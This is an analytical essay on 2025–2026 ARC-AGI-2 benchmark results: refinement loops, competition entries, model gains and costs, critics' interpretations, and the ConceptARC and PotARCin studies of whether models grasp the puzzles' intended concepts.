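| Round | Rule | Result on pair 1 | Result on pair 2 | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one blue cell after the red | 2 8 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 8 0 0 0 | 11 of 12 |
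| 1 | Mirror the red cells at the far end, in blue | 2 0 0 0 0 8 | 2 2 0 0 8 8 | 6 of 12 |
| 2 | After the red, put as many blue cells as there are red ones | 2 8 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 8 8 0 0 | 12 of 12 |

The loop keeps the rule that got 11 cells right and sends the model the correction that the fourth cell in pair 2 should have been blue. One blue cell was enough for one red cell but not for two, so the model changes "one" to "as many as there are red ones". The new rule fits both pairs and turns the test row into 0 2 2 8 8 0.

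That answer could still be wrong, because another rule also fits both pairs: add blue until the coloured cells reach twice as far from the left edge as the red ones did. That rule would make the test row 0 2 2 8 8 8. The loop can't choose between the two rules, because its only feedback comes from the demonstrations, and both rules reproduce them. ARC allows two attempts, so a system can submit both rows, but with three such rules it would have to guess.

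Pang's system followed the same cycle but wrote Python. It kept a growing library of programs, so an idea from one task could help with a later one. It solved about four fewer puzzles than Berman's, at roughly an eighth of the cost.

### The 2025 competition

ARC Prize's annual competition excludes commercial models. Entrants upload their programs to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The computing budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), but nobody won the grand prize.

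The top score was 24.03%, at 20 cents per task, by NVARC, a team whose members Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget work at NVIDIA. They started with a language model of four billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and trained it on many artificial puzzles. During the test they used test-time training, as the 2024 winners had. This brief retraining usually uses many variants of a task's demonstrations, made by, for example, rotating the grids or swapping colours.

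Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop. Berman's program revises a written rule and NVARC's revises a network's weights, but both make these revisions based on their errors on the demonstrations.

The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second with 16.53%. They replaced their earlier model, which wrote out its answer from beginning to end, with one that fills in a masked grid and then revises its output. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using a more heavily engineered form of test-time training. The fourth- and fifth-place teams scored under 7%, so the winner's result is a poor guide to what a typical entry could do.

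The first and third paper prizes went to even smaller systems. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a hidden working state. At each of up to 16 steps, it updates the working state several times, then rewrites the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It starts from random numbers and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description that would reproduce the puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, but its 4% on ARC-AGI-2 is within the range Chollet and colleagues attribute to chance.

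Small systems improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. When the benchmark launched, the ARChitects' 2024 program scored 3% at 25 cents per task. Eight months later, NVARC scored 24% for slightly less money, on a different set of hidden tasks that ARC Prize had matched for difficulty. NVARC didn't run a larger model at test time, so this gain is the best support in these results for the view that new methods matter more than size. Its training on artificial puzzles weakens that support somewhat, because Chollet counts training on masses of similar puzzles as memorising.

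NVIDIA advertised the result as beating far larger and more expensive models, which was true of Grok 4 and GPT-5. By the time ARC Prize announced the winners in December, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher, though Gemini cost about four times as much per task and Claude about eleven times as much.

### Stronger models without a loop

The largest gains came from replacing one commercial model with the next. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% in November 2025. Three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, and the cost per task rose by only 15 cents. Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's announcement of that score and cost. *Gemini Takes the Lead* found that, on a separate set of tests, the newer model used about as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) as the older one, so longer reasoning explains little of the jump.

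GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 17.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9%, but some of the 35-point gain may come from a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI ran each model at its maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2's maximum was a new setting above GPT-5.1's.

A model's score can depend heavily on its effort setting. In August 2026, ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reported four scores for the model: 27.6% at low effort, 61.3% at medium, 65.1% at high and 67.1% at the highest. Most of the gain came from moving from low to medium. At the highest setting, Grok 4.6 cost 76 cents per task, less than Grok 4 had cost thirteen months earlier, and scored four times as high.

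Prices had also fallen on the older test. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) notes that Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for 49 cents per task, down from $200 eleven months earlier.

None of this explains why the newer models were better. Their makers may have used more computing power, better data or new training methods. ARC Prize suspected that exposure to public ARC puzzles had also helped, but it could not measure how much.

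### How much the loops added

The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to compare the same model with and without a loop.

| Model | Alone | With a loop | Gain in points | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 15.9% | 26.0% (Pang) | 10 | $2 to $4, then about $4 |
| Grok 4 | 15.9% | 29.4% (Berman) | 13.5 | $2 to $4, then about $30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% (Poetiq) | 23 | $0.81, then $31 |
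| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | about 54% (Poetiq, self-reported) | about 16 | $2.20, then about $60 |

One of these comparisons is open to doubt. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, first wrote that Berman had used Grok 4 and then corrected this to a mixture of models from five companies. Berman's own account names only Grok 4.

Refinement loops were usually expensive. Poetiq's raised the cost of running Gemini 3 Pro about 38-fold. It was still better value than Google's Deep Think preview, which added only 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and cost more than twice as much as Poetiq's system. Pang's loop was the exception, adding ten points to Grok 4's score while costing little more than Grok 4 alone.

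The loops' share of the total rise changed over time. By mid-September 2025, the record was 20.8 points above Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. Grok 4 on its own accounted for 7.3 of those points, and Berman's loop added the other 13.5, or about two-thirds. In early December, the record was 45 points above Opus 4, with Gemini 3 Pro and Poetiq's loop each contributing about half. By February 2026, it was 76 points above, and the system that held it used no outside loop.

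Refinement loops therefore reached high scores only slightly earlier than models did without them. Berman reached 29.4% two months before Gemini 3 Pro passed that score without a loop. Poetiq announced its result on 20 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro matched it three weeks later. TechTalks took Poetiq's success as a sign that progress was moving away from pure scaling, but within three months Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 23 points higher than Poetiq at about a thirtieth of the cost.

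This way of splitting the credit does not account for the fact that a loop needs a model that can use its feedback. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that Berman's plain-English method did not work with models weaker than Grok 4. Loops that write code can work with weaker models. In 2024, ARC Prize reported that Berman's Python version had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 14% to 53.6%. That 40-point gain is larger than any in the table, perhaps because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning training and did little checking of its own.

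Reasoning models also check their own work, which makes it harder to separate gains from better models and gains from refinement loops. ARC Prize's review quotes reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution broke one of the puzzle's constraints and looked for another solution. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro reached the answer in 96 tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize regards such long reasoning as refinement inside the model, and it expected companies to build more of the outside developers' techniques into their products. If they did so in the models of February 2026, some of the gain credited here to better models came from loops that outsiders couldn't switch off to measure their effect.

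## How critics explained the rise on ARC-AGI-2

Critics who commented on the rise accepted the verified scores but differed over its cause and how much it mattered. Some credited refinement loops and program search, while others thought models had in effect practised for the test. Others objected to the price per answer, or doubted that success at the puzzles had much to do with general intelligence. These views are compatible, and Mike Knoop held three of them.

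### Loops and program search

Gary Marcus offered his explanation in July 2025, before most of the rise had happened. He published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* the same month Grok 4 scored 15.9%. Marcus credited the gains in o3 and Grok 4 to neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He argued that researchers who had spent decades trying to suppress the idea had accidentally proved it right. On this view, a better score is evidence against scaling, because the gain came from what developers had added to the network.

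Marcus did not fault the labs for adopting such methods. When someone on X later asked why he saw their new use of harnesses (the software around a model) and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, he replied that he didn't. He pointed to this essay and to another that called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance in AI since the language model.

In the annual review that ARC Prize (2025) published on 5 December, Knoop also attributed much of the rise to refinement loops. He called them the central theme of the year's progress towards AGI and wrote that, from an information theory standpoint, "refinement is intelligence".

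Poetiq's result is the best evidence for this explanation. Its loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, so the 23-point gain can't have come from a bigger or better-trained model.

But models without an outside loop soon did as well or better. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* describes Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think as far ahead of Pang's and Berman's systems. That was true of Deep Think, which scored 45%, but Gemini 3 Pro beat Berman's system by less than two points, at about a thirty-seventh of the cost per task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro was also better and cheaper than OpenAI's then-current model, GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6% at $1.17 per task. Three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%, again with no outside loop.

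A defender can reply that long reasoning is itself a loop inside the model. This is plausible for Deep Think, but Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task in 96 tokens, which leaves little room to try an idea and revise it. That is only one easy task, but nobody outside Google knows how much of the model's score depended on long reasoning.

Berman's change of method also weakens the neurosymbolic explanation. He replaced Python programs, which are explicitly symbolic, with rules in English. He told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that models had by then become strong enough to reason about such rules and check them. So the most clearly symbolic part of his system shrank as the models improved. If English sentences that a network reads and writes count as symbols, every reasoning model is neurosymbolic, and the term no longer describes an alternative to what the labs were doing.

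François Chollet's version is narrower and easier to defend. He criticized pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Decoder reports his argument that models grew massively up to GPT-4.5 but barely improved on the original ARC. At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, Chollet (2025) stated in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

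The ARC-AGI-2 results do not contradict this, since every high scorer was a reasoning model. But they do not support the broader claim that scaling failed. Companies make reasoning models by training language models further with more data and computing power, which is also scaling in the ordinary sense.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and does badly on anything else. Hidden test tasks are the standard protection, because a model can't solve them by memorisation alone. In the December review, Knoop argued that reasoning models had weakened this protection. They can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they have seen, so a model trained on a lot of public ARC material can do well on hidden tasks that are similar enough to the public ones. He believed this was happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could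 not tell whether companies intended it. Chollet and colleagues repeated the claim in their technical report of January 2026.

Their evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends a model each puzzle as lists of digits, with instructions that don't refer to ARC or colours. Yet Deep Think's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC's puzzle viewer assigns to 3 and 6. A model with no ARC data in its training would have no reason to treat the digits as colours, and would be unlikely to guess two of the ten colours correctly.

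Deep Think had almost certainly seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because the public tasks had been online for years and many papers and blog posts discuss them. Recognising the format could help by leading a model to look for objects, symmetry and counting, but it does not supply the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues thought the exposure helped but said they could not measure by how much. One way to find out would be to shuffle the colour codes or replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols and see how far scores fall, but neither the review nor the technical report describes such a test.

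NVARC's winning entry, a small model trained on artificial puzzles, scored 24% on the fully private tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much practice can achieve without a leak. A commercial lab could do something similar because, as Andrej Karpathy argued in his review of 2025, a benchmark with checkable answers is automatically also a training environment. He was writing about benchmarks in general, and no evidence has come out that a particular lab did this for ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder put the idea that AI is optimized for benchmarks in the headline of its 2025 article, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

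The hidden tasks still rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that models memorized published answers, because each task has its own rule and nobody had published the answers. Some semi-private tasks may have leaked, but only a large leak could explain a rise from 9% to 77%. Hidden tasks protect less well against practice on similar tasks, because practice on the public set helps more the more closely the hidden set resembles it.

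On 18 November 2025, the day Gemini 3 came out, Knoop said in an interview that the model had roughly doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-2 yet failed dozens of ARC-AGI-1 tasks through obvious mistakes, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025). He called the pattern a mystery. Neither familiarity with the puzzles nor a general ability to reason easily explains it. Familiarity should have helped most on the older puzzles, whose public versions date from 2019, and a model with a general ability to reason should not have made obvious mistakes on them.

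In the same interview, he dismissed the idea that Google had gamed the benchmark. Less than three weeks later, he wrote that models were overfitting to it. The two statements are compatible, because gaming implies intent and in December he left open whether the overfitting was intentional. He also credited the models with real progress and some fluid intelligence, without which, in his account, they could not have exploited the similarity between public and hidden tasks.

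### The price of an answer

The cost objection began with o3-preview. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, calculated that its expensive setting produced about 137 pages for each of its 1,024 attempts at a task. That is some 43 million words per task, about as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve the puzzles in about four minutes. Ord granted that this was something, but denied that intelligence solves puzzles this way. Yarrow Bouchard later quoted these figures on the Effective Altruism Forum as a reason for losing interest in the result.

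Knoop made the objection more precise on 5 December 2025. He wrote that for puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 format, engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching the prize's accuracy target, while closing the efficiency gap still required science and new ideas. ARC Prize likewise plots cost beside accuracy on its leaderboard because it describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources.

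The next table shows the average cost of a solved puzzle for each system, calculated by dividing its cost per task by its share of correct answers. Most of the scores and costs appeared in the previous section. Those for Claude Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Berman's loop, using Grok 4 | 29.4% | about $30 | $103 |
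| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45% | $77.16 | $171 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's loop, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | $57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 85.0% | $1.87 | $2.20 |
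| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6, highest effort | 67.1% | $0.76 | $1.13 |

ARC Prize's payments to its human testers, including the fee for coming, came to about $11 to $12 per correct grid, assuming each person came once. Gemini 3 Pro was cheaper than that in November 2025, though it solved only about half as large a share of the puzzles as people did. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a larger share than the average tester at about a tenth of the price. The payments had to be high enough to bring strangers to a conference room, so they overstate what three minutes of a person's thinking is worth. But even the $5 bonus for each solved task was more than most of the newer models cost per task.

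Knoop's statement about efficiency was soon outdated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Poetiq's loop within three months at about a thirtieth of the cost. Google has not explained how, so the improvement may have come from a new idea of the kind Knoop thought necessary, or from engineering alone.

Loops also became cheaper to run. According to The Decoder, Poetiq reported spending under $8 per task on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, about a quarter of its cost with Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* quotes an estimate that efficiency on ARC-AGI-1 had improved about 390-fold since o3-preview a year earlier. That figure depends on a guess at what o3-preview cost.

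The newer scores also look less like brute force, because Opus 4.8 reached most of its top score at the cheapest setting. It scored 62.2% at low effort for $1.68 per task, 71.7% at medium for $2.39 and 72.1% at high for $2.74. The step from medium to high added the equivalent of about half a puzzle.

GPT-5.5's $1.87 per puzzle, however, paid for roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning, about half the length of the first Harry Potter book. People need far fewer words to solve a puzzle in under three minutes, so Ord's contrast still holds when measured by the amount of reasoning, although the gap is far smaller than it was for o3-preview.

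It is unclear whether this inefficiency matters. Toby Crisford, replying to Bouchard on the forum, distinguished between needing a lot of training data and needing a lot of computation to answer. If a system can do a task only after training on masses of data, he argued, it is fair to suspect memorisation. Heavy computation when answering is harder to dismiss, because nobody really knows how much computation the human brain uses, and AGI might need a lot. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, too, the serious complaint against these models would be about how much training data they needed, which the price per task does not measure.

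### Real progress with little bearing on AGI

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post of 22 November 2025, claimed that language models had made "no progress" on generalisation or data efficiency. Two days later, Crisford objected in the discussion under the post that o3 had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, which surely counted as some progress on both. Bouchard replied that the results on the two ARC tests were "a really cool science project" but did not feel like fundamental research progress on AGI, except in a very narrow sense.

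The comment names o3, whose best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 6.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% four days before the post appeared, so Bouchard was judging the rise by one of its earliest results.

Bouchard supported the judgement with two comparisons. A person who climbs a tree is closer to the Moon than a friend on the ground, but no closer to getting there. Image classifiers improved a great deal between 2015 and 2025 but, in Bouchard's view, came no closer to seeing as people or other mammals do. In both comparisons, Bouchard assumed that the current approach won't reach general intelligence. Crisford and Bouchard were arguing about whether that is true, and neither the comparisons nor a higher score can settle it.

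Crisford argued more specifically that if language models generalise extremely weakly, they should fail ARC puzzles however many attempts they make, because o3-preview submitted its most common answer rather than trying until one was marked correct. Crisford thought GPT-3's most common answer would still have been wrong after a trillion attempts. The method worked for o3 because its individual attempts were good enough to produce the right answer more often than any wrong one.

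Bouchard conceded in the reply that systems could improve their generalisation and data efficiency incrementally, and that in a very technical sense almost any advance in AI does so, but called this a technicality that misses the substance. Bouchard had moved from denying any progress to denying that the results meaningfully closed the gap to general intelligence, a claim that is easier to defend and harder to test.

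In May, Bouchard had considered the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard the best available measure of progress towards AGI. In the November post, Bouchard wrote that the best way to track progress "remains qualitative", by following research on six basic problems. Bouchard also considered AGI very unlikely within the next five to ten years.

Some evidence suggests that the puzzles are less isolated from other tasks than the science-project remark implies. Knoop listed ARC-AGI-2 alongside two other results from 2025, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score on the problems of a leading university programming contest, and credited all three to reasoning systems. If ARC-AGI-2 measured only skill with grids, there would be no particular reason for its scores to rise along with results in mathematics and programming. But all three involve problems with clear right answers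 and plenty of related training material, so together they support a claim about that kind of problem, a category much wider than coloured grids but narrower than everything people can do.

Marcus reached a similar verdict on Gemini 3 without using ARC. In *Hot take on Google’s Gemini 3*, published the day after the model's launch, he called it a great model by the standards of language models and noted that it topped most benchmarks, but said it still hallucinated, was still unreliable and still reasoned badly about the visual and physical world. He concluded, "In short, scaling isn’t getting us to AGI." Those faults are good reasons to deny that Gemini 3 was AGI, but they are weaker evidence about where scaling leads, since a new model can have the same faults to a lesser degree. He did not mention ARC-AGI-2, on which Gemini 3 had just doubled the record, and he appears to have written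 nothing about GPT-5.2's score either. He had also not mentioned the 3% result in April, so his case did not depend on this benchmark.

### How Chollet and Knoop changed their views

Chollet's biggest change of mind, about what the new systems could do, came before ARC-AGI-2 existed. In a 20 December 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. Six months earlier, he had doubted that a language model would reach such a score within a year. He kept his view of pretraining, which he restated at NeurIPS almost a year after the o3 statement.

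When Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, he again treated the result as progress in fluid intelligence. He thought larger models would not be enough, but according to the newsletter Smol AI, he projected that AI would reach parity with people around 2030. Bouchard agreed with him about larger models but thought AGI very unlikely on that timescale.

Knoop conceded more about ARC-AGI-2 itself. In June 2025 he had taken the labs' uniform failure on the test as a sign that AGI needed new ideas. By December he thought better engineering could largely close the remaining gap in accuracy. He also argued more generally that reasoning systems could now reliably automate work in any field where a model has enough knowledge and can check its answers, with "no new science needed". He considered long reasoning as important an invention as the transformer, the network design behind modern language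 models.

He kept his June conclusion but gave a different argument for it. People can reason about things they know little about, he wrote, while a model's reasoning is only as good as its knowledge of the subject. He thought AGI still required new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, and he placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "well within the realm of science fiction". He no longer expected ARC-AGI-2 to show when such ideas had arrived. That would take new benchmarks, and he thought new ideas would be needed to beat the games his team was building for ARC-AGI-3.

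## Do correct answers show abstraction? The ConceptARC experiments, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize scores only the grid, so higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 could not settle Melanie Mitchell's doubt about whether a correct answer shows that a model understands the idea behind a puzzle. In 2025 her group tested this more directly by asking models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that models often reached correct answers through rules the puzzles' designers had not intended.

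In one of their puzzles, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead stated a rule about the digits that stand for the colours. The rule takes the least common colours, sorts their digits from low to high and picks the second, or the only one if there is just one. It fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer. The invented rows below show how both rules can give the right answer.

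```
Pair 1     2 4 7        ->    4
Pair 2     1 1 3 6 6    ->    3

Test A     1 5 8        ->    5 by either rule
Test B     8 2 5        ->    2 by position, 5 by Claude's rule
```

Both rules give the right answer on test A and differ only on test B. A person looking at coloured squares could not have come up with Claude's rule, because it relies on the numbers that stand for the colours, an arbitrary code that people never see.

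### The puzzles, the solvers and the marking

Mitchell and two colleagues published ConceptARC in 2023 as a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1. It covers 16 concepts, such as inside versus outside and horizontal versus vertical. Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids apiece, or 480 grids in all. Because each task is based on one simple concept, the rule its designers intended is fairly clear.

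Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented the puzzles as digits or as images, with or without letting the models write and run Python code. They ran o3 at low and medium effort and the other two at roughly medium. Each model had one attempt per grid, while ARC Prize allows two, and had to return a rule in plain English along with the grid.

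The human results came from the 2023 study, in which paid online workers saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editor. They also wrote down their rules, but the study collected these only for correct answers.

The team then sorted all the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong, and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. An intended rule uses the concept the task was built around. An unintended rule fits every demonstration without using that concept, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

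| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

When the tasks were presented as text, o3 at medium effort did slightly better than people. Some of the other models' errors had nothing to do with reasoning. Claude, for example, often wrote its grid in the wrong format. Without Python, it would have scored 72.5% if the team had accepted those answers.

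Scores also depended on the type of answer. On counting tasks, which often need only a short row of cells, o3 with Python scored 80% and people 61%. On tasks that involve cleaning up a noisy picture, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Those tasks require copying out most of the grid, so a model can lose marks even if it understands the task.

### What accuracy hides in text

The next table covers correct answers only. The models worked from text at medium effort with Python.

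| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, unclear rules left out | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

About a fifth of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended rule, compared with about 4% of people's correct answers. The first version of the paper reported a wider gap for o3, 28% against 3%. That comparison was uneven because the 28% included rules that o3 gave with wrong grids, and nobody had collected such rules from people.

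Some of the unintended rules relied on the size of the colour numbers, as Claude's did. Claude used a different kind of rule in a task about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, choosing the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That happened to work for every test grid of the task, but it would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was more solid. In another task only two answers were plausible, so a model could guess between them and be right about half the time without using the concept.

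The authors think accuracy overstates ability when the tasks are given as text, and multiplying the two tables shows why. With Python, o3 scored 2.6 points above people, but only 55% of its grids were both correct and based on the intended rule. For people the share was about two-thirds, assuming that their unclear rules were like the rest.

When o3's reasoning effort on ConceptARC was raised from low to medium, without Python, its accuracy rose by nine points, but the share of grids for which it stated the intended rule rose only from 54% to 55%. The share with an unintended rule rose from 21% to 28%. This is one model, run once at each setting, but it suggests that extra computing power can raise a score without making a model use the intended concept more often.

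### What accuracy hides in images

With images, the error runs the other way. The table counts all 480 grids, including those the models got wrong, at medium effort.

| Input | Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with Python | o3 | 75.6% | 57% |
| Text, with Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% |
| Text, with Python | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% |
| Images | o3 | 5.6% | 30% |
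| Images, with Python | o3 | 29.2% | 40% |
| Images, with Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 24% |
| Images, with Python | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14% |

When o3 worked from images without Python, it stated the intended rule five times as often as it produced the right grid. It and the other models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Python helped o3 by letting it run image-processing software on the picture, but even with Python, such errors affected about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's.

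Psychologists call this a gap between performance and competence. Mitchell compares it to a classic question about infants in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. Young babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. They may not know that it still exists, or they may know but lack the memory and coordination to search for it.

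The table also shows that Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did when tasks were given as text, although it scored 20 points lower, a result the paper does not stress. Accuracy overstated o3's grasp of the concepts and slightly understated Claude's, so the mismatch between accuracy and grasp does not depend only on whether tasks are given as text or images.

### From "lagging humans" to performance and competence

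The project began with a smaller workshop paper, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, which covered only o3. The full study, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, followed in October 2025, and Mitchell published a summary for general readers on 6 October. The first version of the study concluded that models "still lag humans in abstract reasoning". It also made the point that accuracy misleads in both directions, which became the main theme in the title of the October 2026 version.

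In the later version, Beger and colleagues now say explicitly that they do not regard unintended rules as incorrect, only as different from the ones people would use. They also added a check of whether the stated rules match the grids, which the first version had said was needed.

### How far the stated rules can be trusted

A model might describe a different method from the one it used to produce a grid, so the team compared each stated rule with its grid. In text, the rule and grid matched in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. Mitchell cites this agreement in her NeurIPS post as evidence that the rules reflect how the models got their answers, though she calls such rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

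When o3's grid is correct, a match with an unintended rule is weak evidence that o3 used that rule, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. Wrong grids are better evidence. Nearly half of o3's unintended rules came with a wrong grid, and most of those grids must match the stated rule, since only 2% of o3's answers failed to match. The model is unlikely to have produced the particular wrong grid that its stated rule would produce without using something like that rule. So o3 probably relied on unintended rules in at least a tenth of its answers, but it remains unclear whether it also did so when its answers were correct.

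The human figures are less certain. For nearly 19% of the correct grids that people produced, the rule they gave was too vague to classify or they gave none. If all of those people had missed the intended concept, the human share of intended rules would fall from 91% to 74%, about level with o3 and Gemini and below Claude. That is unlikely, because people can understand the idea behind a puzzle and still describe it vaguely, but the real gap between people and models could be much smaller than the reported one.

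The models' rules also varied from run to run. The team ran 48 of the test grids three times each, and a model's rule received the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases. o3 could usually find the intended concept, but not reliably. It gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the grids across all its text runs.

A more basic objection is to the label "unintended" itself. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss a model's strategy as incompetent because it differs from a human one. In ConceptARC, Gemini decided whether a cell lay outside a shape by checking whether the cell touched an empty area that reached the border of the grid. The team classed this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between cells. But having an open path to the border is a valid definition of being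 outside a closed shape, and it works for shapes of any size. Claude's bounding-box rule, by contrast, breaks as soon as the shapes change. The share of unintended rules therefore doesn't measure how many rules would fail on a new example.

Mitchell cares about human concepts because people need to predict how these systems will behave in a world organised around human ideas. That is reasonable, but it means the real test is whether the models fail on variations that people handle easily. She asked for such tests in December 2024, and the ConceptARC study mostly does not provide them.

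### Newer models and harder checks

The October 2026 version includes one variation, on a newer model. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and #, which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged, and gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC tasks in both forms. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, where it kept about four-fifths of its original score. The team concludes that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits. But models may also read grids of punctuation less well for reasons unrelated to ARC, so swapping the digits among themselves would have been a cleaner test.

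*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether newer models could use a rule in other ways. It added five exercises to each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, each in a fresh conversation. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from an output to an input.

| Model | Usual test grid | All five exercises |
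|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% to 89% | 58%, 47% and 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |

Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but did as well as Claude on the five exercises, so the ordinary score poorly predicts this wider skill. However, part of the drop occurs because a model must pass all five exercises. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time.

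GPT-5.4's results also depended on luck. The team took 20 tasks on which the model had passed every exercise and tried ten new versions of the exercises for each. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of them. On 50 new tasks that the team wrote, no model passed all five exercises more than 8% of the time.

The paper also reports that models "frequently contradict" rules they have correctly written as programs. On ARC-AGI-1, when a model's program was right but its answer to another exercise was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a right program and a wrong answer will almost always disagree. The results still show that models can turn a rule into working code and yet go wrong when they meet the rule in another form.

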